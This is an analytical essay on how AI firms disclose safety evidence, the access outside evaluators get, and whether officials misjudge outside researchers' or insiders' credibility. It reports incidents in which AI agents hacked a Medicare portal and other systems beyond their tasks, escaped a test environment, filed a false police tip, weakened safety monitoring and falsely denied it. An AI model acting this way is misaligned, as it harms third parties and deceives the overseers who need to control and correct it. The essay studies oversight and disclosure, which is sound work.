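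### What METR read and the public did not

Control over who sees the evidence is much better documented. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this argument in October. They read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

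They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they judged that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make its models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

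Someone who had read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about July's models for the wrong reason. This is a problem for later models because each new model tends to be more capable than the last, and an argument that relies on models' limited capability stops working at some point. A reader would then need to know the state of the monitoring.

Evidence that a firm keeps private is not always unfavorable to it, as METR found when Anthropic answered its questions about the earlier sabotage report. An outsider who knows that a passage is missing cannot tell whether it would raise or lower her estimate of the risk. METR's October review was also fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for evaluators.

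METR had that kind of access when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed of that research affects how long anyone has to find the faults in one model before the next arrives. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some of the redactions are difficult even to describe.

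In the sabotage report, by contrast, the hidden passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic still has a respectable reason for withholding the material here, since a rival could use a faster research method to build more dangerous models. The redacted material also would not have settled the question for everybody, because METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are also very unsure how to combine it.

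Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its own research is a mild case of a firm avoiding acknowledgement. In the public version of its August report, the company described a large speed-up that fell short of doubling its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

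Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but it omitted the company's doubt, and a reader would naturally take it to mean that the research was safely below the threshold. Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat, which it repaired without publishing a report, is a plainer example of such an omission.

### From event to disclosure

Incidents are easier to judge than redactions because they have dates. The best-documented incident is the breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

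Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

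The email reported that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing.

The Australian government caused part of the remaining delay. Nobody at Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government had made the breach public by 24 September. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack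 in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

Anthropic's case began on 18 July, when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

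The police system marked the tip as spam and no detective followed it up. Anthropic came across the tip in its own test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and published it on 9 October along with other unintended actions by its models. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

| | Medicare breach (OpenAI) | False police tip (Anthropic) |
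|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
| Firm finds it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Firm tells the people affected | 10 September | By 9 October |
| Public learns of it | By 24 September | 9 October |
| Time before the firm knew | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from finding it to telling the public | At least 43 days | 11 days |

Anthropic was slower to notice, but OpenAI took longer to tell anyone after noticing. The most troubling part of either timeline is the 29 days OpenAI took to email Services Australia after documenting the breach, though it may have needed some of that time to check what had happened. The flaw was still there when Services Australia's staff tested for it in September, so an attacker could have used it during those 29 days, while OpenAI knew of it and the agency did not.

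The 72 days before Anthropic found the tip are a different problem, because the company had the log but no one there had read the relevant part. After its first search of its logs missed a January 2026 break-in by one of its models, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. On 9 September it reported finding no other case as severe. Nineteen days later it found the police tip, which had either fallen outside that search or not been judged equally serious.

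iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its agent was hacking another company, according to people familiar with one investigation.

Evidence about a model's hazards sometimes comes from outside the firm that made it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations. The institute published this on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. However, the institute ran the test with Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

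### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evidence also leaves a firm through its staff. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

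The three fired safety researchers responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and it had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

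Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs, and a company can enforce the rule without wanting to hide a danger. An outsider can't judge whether OpenAI was right without knowing what the three shared and with whom, which OpenAI has also kept private.

The researchers also warned of a "chilling" effect on their colleagues, as Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. This effect could occur whichever side is right about the rule. An employee who cannot tell from the dismissals what the rule forbids will probably be more cautious than it requires, and may stop telling evaluators things she is entitled to tell them.

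### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Critics of AI firms often compare them with tobacco companies, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* asks readers to guess whether quotations came from recent pundits on AI regulation or from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The comparison fits some of the rhetoric, but it fits the evidence about hazards less well.

In the 1980s, a Philip Morris laboratory in Germany tested cigarette smoke on animals and found that smoke from the burning end, which bystanders breathe, was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. The company did not publish the comparison. Schick and Glantz described it in 2005, in *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke*, using internal documents. Outsiders got such documents from the tobacco industry through leaks and, above all, lawsuits.

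Meta's 67% failure rate is the closest parallel, since it also came out through a lawsuit. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot that makes them look bad. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had released 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

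Anthropic is also frank in parts of its risk report. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has headings about direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These admissions are embarrassing for a company that markets itself as safety-focused, and Anthropic made them without a court order.

A long list of published incidents can still be misleading. Only OpenAI knows how many cases it considered and left out, and some incidents were likely to become public anyway because they had victims. Outsiders can test a chatbot that is on sale, much as independent scientists could study smokers without help from Philip Morris, but they cannot test a model that a firm uses only internally. Almost everything the public knows about the unreleased models in Anthropic's report, including one that the company calls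 "Model 2", comes from Anthropic and the evaluators it chose.

### Withheld, late, prompt and unknown

A complaint about hidden evidence means different things depending on what the firm knew at the time, so the table sorts the main cases by that knowledge. Some cases appear twice because their status changed.

| What the firm did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Knew and withheld | Meta's 67% failure rate, until the lawsuit; Anthropic's examples about its monitoring; most of the key evidence on how fast its research is going |
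| Knew and disclosed late | The Medicare breach, from 12 August at the latest |
| Disclosed promptly after finding out | The false police tip; Anthropic's first three break-ins |
| Did not know, and nor did anyone else | The January break-in, until August; the police tip, until 28 September; how well current tests detect misalignment |

Anthropic announced the first three break-ins on 30 July, about a week after it began its review, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is prompt measured from discovery, but the organisations whose systems the models entered would reasonably count from April, when the earliest of the three took place. OpenAI's low score for self-harm in long conversations does not fit any one row, because it is unclear when the company first ran those tests. It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of many of its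 19 cases, so their age alone does not show whether the company delayed disclosing them or found them late.

The withheld evidence gives the most support to the view that the public gets less than its fair share of knowledge, though some of it supports that view more than the rest. Parents could have used Meta's failure rate to protect their children. Very few people could protect themselves with details of how quickly Anthropic's research is going, but officials need those details to decide whether the industry should slow down. For that material, access for officials and evaluators might be a fair share. In the Medicare case, late disclosure harmed a government agency rather than a person, and it is hard to see any prejudice in it, since OpenAI had not doubted anything that Services Australia told it.

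The evidence that nobody has is a larger problem than the table suggests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of whether people might lose control of AI systems is at an early stage. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model behave better or has only taught it to do well on the tests. Anthropic's risk report lists similar doubts, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Disclosure would not resolve these doubts, because the firms do not have the answers either.

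Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks producing new evidence is more urgent than checking companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to check. She wants outside investigators to help produce this evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists outside the companies struggle to take part because of what she calls a "massive information asymmetry". They would bring different incentives, since a catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone and they gain far less than company staff from faster development. She also points out that firms learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, so a method that one company does not publish is usually missing from its rivals' models.

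## Whether outside researchers are given less credibility than they deserve

An outside researcher who warns an official about an AI model may fail to convince him either because the firm kept her from getting strong evidence or because he discounts good evidence. These two problems are easy to confuse because what she can prove depends on what the firm lets her see.

### What each kind of access lets a researcher establish

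In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to a model, information about it, and time to study it. Someone with an ordinary account has little of any of these. She can test a product only after its release, and if it refuses to explain how to make a poison, she can't tell whether the model couldn't answer or a filter blocked the answer. The firm's usage limits may also keep her from collecting enough answers for a reliable estimate.

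"Black-box" access lets an outside researcher question a model before release and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. If the firm switches off the filters, she can also test what the model can do without them. But she sees answers only to the questions she asks. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

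"Grey-box" access gives a tester a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. She can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. She may also be able to train the model further on her own data, which can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss. "White-box" access lets her examine all the calculations inside the model and look for patterns associated with lying, for example. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results but carry the greatest risk that someone will steal the model or copy its design.

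Outside researchers need records and interviews to learn how a company behaves, because they can't learn this by examining its model, however closely. For example, a company might report only the results it got with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way around them. The full internal results would reveal this. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors read records of decisions and interview staff in several departments to learn how people make decisions in practice.

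| What the researcher can see | What she can establish | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | That a certain prompt gets a harmful answer | What the model can do without its filters; anything that happens before release |
| A model's answers before release | Some dangerous abilities, and roughly how well the filters work | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
| The model's internals | A more accurate estimate of what it can do, including abilities that prompts miss | How the firm uses the model and responds to warnings |
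| Company records and staff | Whether the firm's public claims match its own tests | Deliberate deception by the firm |

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, so auditors could not rule out such deception at that time.

Lack of time can also limit outside evaluators, who usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones in three weeks or less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

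Outside researchers may also arrive too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argued in September 2026 that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses only internally.

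### From less access to less belief

A company has inside knowledge of its model but also a conflict of interest when it makes claims about it. Outside researchers may have no such conflict, but they often lack access. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this as the main reason to give independent auditors confidential information. Without that information, a researcher's tests can miss hazards and raise false alarms. An official who knows this gives her warnings little weight. The firm can then cite her modest record as a reason to keep limiting her access, so her next test has the same problems.

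An example with invented numbers shows how much of the problem comes from each step. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 models have a certain hazard, so an official who knows nothing else about a model should put the chance at 20%. An outside test that detects the hazard half the time and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe models would flag 10 of the 20 hazardous models and 8 of the 80 safe ones. A model it flags therefore has a 10 in 18 chance of being hazardous, or about 56%. An inside test that detects the hazard 90% of the time and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe models would flag 18 hazardous models and 4 safe ones, so a model it flags has an 18 in 22 chance of being hazardous, or about 82%.

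Now suppose the outside test flags a model, the researcher tells the official, and he raises his estimate only from 20% to 25%. He is treating the test as if it flagged 30 of the 80 safe models instead of 8. The gap between 25% and 56% is a credibility deficit, since her evidence warrants more belief than he gives it. The gap between 56% and 82% exists because the firm did not let her run the better test. An official who settled on 56% would be judging her evidence correctly, so this second gap is not a credibility deficit.

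Whether the credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice depends on why the official made his mistake. If he confused her test with a cruder one, Fricker would call it an innocent error. If he assumes that people who have never built an AI model cannot understand one, and keeps believing this whatever evidence they show him, his prejudice wrongs her as a knower.

When a firm denies a researcher access, the resulting gap is not a testimonial injustice to her, because nobody has misjudged her. It may still be a distributive injustice if the firm had no good reason to refuse (protecting trade secrets is sometimes a good reason), and the victims would mostly be the people who needed the answer. The researcher has a complaint of her own if the firm refused because it feared what she would find, but on Fricker's account that is closer to manipulation than to prejudice.

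The inside test could also have cleared the model. If the two tests err independently, a positive inside test on a model that the outside test has already flagged would raise the official's 56% to about 96%, and a clean one would lower it to about 12%. A firm that is confident in its model therefore has a reason to let the researcher in. If it has already run the inside test, it knows roughly what she would find.

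An official who gives an outside researcher too little credibility when she reports a danger can also give her too much when she finds none. Of the 82 models that pass the outside test, 10 are hazardous, so after a clean result the official should put the chance that the model is hazardous at about 12%. After a clean inside test, he should put it at about 3%. If a firm announces that outside testers found nothing and he lowers his estimate to 3%, he is giving those testers too much credibility.

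Restrictions on publication matter too. Suppose the firm lets the researcher run the inside test but removes the evidence of how rarely it gives false alarms. The official might reasonably guess that the false alarm rate is 25% instead of 5%. The test would then flag 18 hazardous models and 20 safe ones, so a positive result would warrant only about 47% confidence that a model is hazardous. That is less than the outside test warrants if she publishes it in full. So a firm that gives a researcher more access but controls what she can publish may leave her less able to convince people.

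### From safe harbour to embedded evaluators

Most outsiders have never had inside access, and a few years ago many were asking for the more basic protection of being able to test models without being punished for it. A safety tester often has to try to get harmful answers out of a model, which can look like misuse, and a firm could close her account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which firms would promise not to sue or ban people who tested their models in good faith.

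*Frontier AI Auditing* was still asking developers and policymakers for safe harbours in January 2026. Firms have done more for researchers they choose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "inviting external experts" to test the company's models. Invited experts may get much deeper access than Longpre and colleagues asked for, but a safe harbour would also protect researchers who aren't invited.

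In September 2026 the leaders of several AI firms promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), however, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a second-hand summary, adds that Anthropic admitted approving reports from new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Constantin's *OpenAI sets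 out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable when attackers could exploit a flaw, provided the delay has a limit.

The firms feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the precautions under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one firm from working at another at the same time. These precautions reflect doubts about whether evaluators can keep a secret, not about their honesty or competence, so they are not a credibility deficit. But they can limit what evaluators learn. An auditor who works with several companies can notice that one of them lacks a safeguard the others have, and an engineer may be less candid with an evaluator while a colleague is watching.

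### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access". The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

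Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. That right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least lower their confidence appropriately.

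The rule on what employees say is stranger. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that his team often ignores alarms from a monitoring system, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some caution makes sense, since one person may be wrong or have a grudge. But when Apollo has no other way to check the claim, OpenAI decides whether evidence against itself can be published. Apollo can still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

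Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but whom the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that outsiders discover their blind spots by talking with employees.

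*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce is similarly frank about its access, which it calls "not comparable" to an employee's. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models, which outsiders have no other way to test. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

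OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Apollo and Transluce are getting more access than outsiders usually get, and no law required OpenAI to give it, but it is much less than Altman promised.

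The dispute may have worsened since. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training". It also reports that Apollo thinks the terms fall short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If the report is right, the work became narrower than the pilot Apollo announced in November, which covered testing and internal use as well as training. Apollo was "excited" about that version, so it would be useful to have the complaint in Apollo's own words.

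### Whether people disbelieve outsiders

Firms' control over what outside researchers publish is poor evidence that people disbelieve those researchers. A firm would have little reason to edit an evaluator's report if it thought nobody would believe her. Firms' efforts to control publication suggest that they expect the public, investors and officials to take these findings seriously.

There is direct evidence that people find outside researchers credible. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers fixed them before release. NPR reported that METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is going led to calls for new regulation. Because of Anthropic's redactions, people who accepted the assessment's conclusions were relying partly on METR's reputation.

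A review from the previous year is harder to classify. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and recommended changes. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had followed, with reasons, as a careful listener would. One recommendation was to set clear criteria for OpenAI's risk thresholds, and METR wanted to show how OpenAI had responded by comparing a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because drafts are confidential. METR did so and says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some of the evidence about how well OpenAI had listened.

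METR's pilot study with four companies earlier in 2026 had similar limits. Any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they saw it a week before publication and could redact non-public information about themselves. METR says the redactions removed some interesting supporting detail, which it did not flag to readers because it did not consider the detail highly relevant to its conclusions.

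All of these evaluators had privileged access and the firms' consent. An academic with an ordinary account is in a weaker position, and an official may well give her less than the 56% she deserves. This would be difficult to prove, because it requires knowing both what the official believed and how accurate the academic's test was. The firm often holds the information needed to work out the test's accuracy.

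How firms respond to warnings from their own staff is a rough test of how much access matters. If outsiders fail to persuade people only because they lack access, warnings from staff who have it should succeed. The evidence about Meta's AI companions and the allegations about GPT-4o suggest that these warnings sometimes fail too, even though the safety staff in both cases could see far more than any visiting evaluator. Lack of access therefore cannot be the only reason that warnings fail.

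But an executive can believe a warning and overrule it. When Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's safety culture, Altman agreed that there was more to do, which suggests he did not consider Leike unreliable. Executives who believe a warning and launch anyway have the wrong priorities, but they have not committed testimonial injustice. Giving outsiders more access would not fix this by itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings "carry little weight" in decisions about development.

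### Whether "outsider" can be a prejudiced category

"Outsider" is a poor fit for the kind of prejudice that Tom Robinson faced, because being an outsider to an AI firm does not follow a person through life as identity prejudice does. OpenAI may ignore a professor whom a court, a bank and her students all believe, and she would stop being an outsider if she took a job there.

Distrust of outside researchers could be an incidental testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, since an engineer who thinks nothing useful comes from people without access to the model is much like the prejudiced journal referees in her example. But the engineer may be partly right. Outside tests often are less reliable, and Fricker does not count a reliable generalisation as a prejudice. However, firms helped to make this generalisation reliable by restricting access. An official who relies on it is drawing a sensible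 conclusion from a situation that may itself be unfair, so he may do the researcher no testimonial injustice even though the firm has treated her badly.

He should still ask what access she had. Outsiders include Transluce, which takes no money from OpenAI, and Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion, according to Mowshowitz. They also include a doctoral student with a $20 subscription. Their evidence and incentives differ so much that an official who discounts all their claims equally is being careless. If he learns that a researcher ran the inside test and he still stops at 25%, his rule about weak evidence no longer explains his doubt, and prejudice becomes a more likely explanation.

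A firm can choose evaluators unfairly even when everyone believes the evaluators. If it keeps inviting the same few organisations, as the court in Anderson's example keeps calling the same expert witnesses, other researchers never get to show what they know. A firm that prefers people its engineers already know may also unintentionally exclude women or researchers from poorer countries, and the prejudice against them could be systematic.

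A researcher's change of job could help show whether a firm is prejudiced against outside researchers. Suppose a firm dismisses her finding in March, hires her in April, and accepts the same finding in May. The firm had a good reason to change its mind if she ran a better test in between, but if only her employer changed, the firm doubted the finding in March because of who she was.

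## Whether industry insiders are given too much credibility in policy

An official who judges an outside researcher's warning correctly can still underrate a danger if he trusts a firm's assurance too much. This is a particular worry in AI policy, where the firm that wants to sell a model is often the main source of evidence about it. People can disagree about whether officials overrate industry insiders, and about whether anyone suffers an epistemic injustice if they do.

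### Whether excess credibility wrongs anyone

Fricker mostly denies that giving a speaker too much credibility is an injustice. She accepts that people might complain of unfairness when a hearer believes a speaker because of his accent, but she doubts that people compete for credibility as they do for wealth or health care.

Too much credibility can hurt the person who receives it. Fricker imagines a professor who asks a junior colleague to criticise her work before a conference. He admires her too much to be very critical, so she does not get the help she needed. An admiring regulator could similarly hurt a firm if a tougher one would have found a fault before customers did. On Fricker's account, this excess credibility does not insult the professor or the firm as a knower.

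However, giving one speaker too much credibility may wrong other people. Fricker herself calls Tom Robinson's trial "a zero-sum contest" between his word and Mayella Ewell's. Their accounts conflict, so jurors who believe her have to disbelieve him. The philosopher José Medina, a critic of Fricker discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agrees that credibility does not run out. But he argues that hearers judge speakers against one another, so giving one too much credibility is connected to giving another too little.

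Medina argues that giving one speaker too much credibility means giving another too little. This argument is strongest when the speakers contradict each other. A committee that hears a firm call its chatbot safe and a researcher call it dangerous is in much the same position as the jurors in Medina's example, who had to weigh conflicting testimony. But if the firm talks about chatbots and the next witness talks about water use, the committee can overrate the firm without underrating the other witness.

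Fricker could reply that the committee only has to match its trust in each witness to the evidence. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) calls this rule the "Evidentialist Norm" and argues that it cannot rule out two further kinds of testimonial injustice, which it calls distributive and normative. An official who met only the firm could follow the rule, believing the firm as far as its evidence warrants, and still never hear what the researcher would have told him.

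### When influence runs out

In a conference abstract printed in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner accept that credibility is inexhaustible but argue that influence is limited. The idea fits policy well, because an official who has heard ten people still makes only one decision.

Holman and Bruner use the example of diethylstilbestrol, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Soon after American regulators approved it, substantial evidence emerged that it didn't prevent miscarriage and was dangerous to both the woman and her unborn child, but doctors kept prescribing it for more than three decades. Holman and Bruner blame the drug companies' influence, which they say exceeded what the companies' evidence justified and overwhelmed better sources, including the doctors' own experience.

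Holman and Bruner also use a model devised by Zollman, in which members of a group learn from their own trials and from one another's reports. Zollman found that sharing information freely can make the group less likely to reach the truth, because an unlucky run of early results can put everyone off the better option. Holman and Bruner add an "intransigently biased agent", a member who promotes the same conclusion whatever the evidence, and find that Zollman's results no longer hold.

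In their view, overrating this agent causes two injustices. Honest members get the credibility they deserve but have less influence than they should, and the whole community has a harder time discovering the truth. Letting members adjust their trust as they learn improves the group's results, but it also creates the risk that an honest member will believe the biased one over her own experience and start to doubt her ability to know things.

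The first of these is hard to call testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, since nobody has misjudged the honest members. The third is closer to her concerns, because the harms she describes include losing confidence in one's own mind. An AI firm may also differ from the biased agent, which never changes its message. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published evidence against their own products.

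### What a firm's assurance is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose again that 20% of models (200 of every 1,000) have a certain hazard. A firm calls its model safe 98% of the time when the model is safe and 60% of the time when it is hazardous, perhaps because its tests miss the hazard or its managers play it down.

The firm will then call 784 of the 800 safe models safe, along with 120 of the 200 hazardous ones. Of the 904 models it calls safe, 120 are hazardous, or about 13%. The firm's assurance therefore lowers the probability that a model is hazardous only modestly, from 20% to about 13%.

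Now suppose the official thinks the firm would call only 10% of hazardous models safe. He expects 20 of the 804 models with an assurance to be hazardous, so he puts the chance that a model with an assurance is hazardous at 2.5%. The chance based on the firm's record is 13%. He believes the firm more than its record warrants, which is a credibility excess.

Next, an outside researcher reports that her test has flagged the model. As in the earlier example, her test detects the hazard half the time and wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and its errors are independent of the firm's. Among models the firm has called safe, it would flag 60 hazardous ones and about 78 safe ones, so the official should now put the chance that the model is hazardous at 43%. If he overrates the firm, he puts it at only 11%, even though he judges the researcher's test correctly. Holman and Bruner describe this loss of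 influence.

The table also shows what happens if he underrates her test by assuming it gives a false alarm for 37.5% of safe models (30 out of 80, the same mistake as before).

| | He underrates the researcher | He judges the researcher correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **He overrates the firm** | 3% | 11% |
| **He judges the firm correctly** | 17% | 43% |

If the official orders an independent investigation whenever the chance exceeds 20%, he will order one only if he corrects both mistakes. *Adjust Both*, a master's thesis, makes the general argument that a hearer who raises his opinion of an underrated speaker but still overrates another may favour the wrong person. It adds that this can wrong the underrated speaker as a knower when it undermines her trust in herself.

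Whether the official's error is unjust, and to whom, depends on how he arrived at his 10%. He may have a flattering stereotype of people who build technology and keep it even after they have misled him several times, which would be a prejudice in the firm's favour. Or the firm may have hidden its past mistakes, in which case he has made a reasonable estimate from bad evidence and the firm has done something closer to what Watson calls abuse of perceived authority.

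### The people nobody asks

Elizabeth Anderson's example of the outdated list of expert witnesses matters for policy because an official's opinion of a researcher makes no difference if he never hears from her. Anderson distinguishes "transactional" injustice, which occurs in a particular exchange between people, from "structural" injustice, which results from how an institution works. A court that keeps using its old list commits structural injustice even if every official treats every witness fairly.

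Fricker accepts the extension and adds that structural testimonial injustice has to be pre-emptive, meaning it happens before the person says anything. If an expert who isn't on the list testifies in court and the judge distrusts her for that reason, the injustice becomes transactional as well.

A parliamentary committee could easily come to rely on witnesses from AI firms without any prejudice against academics. Suppose its clerk has two days to find witnesses for a hearing on chatbots. The firms have policy staff whose job is to answer her, while the professor she emails is teaching and replies a week later. The clerk keeps a list of the people who came and uses it for the next hearing. After a few years, most of the people on it work for AI firms. The organisers of a summit or an advisory body could get the same result by reinviting last year's participants.

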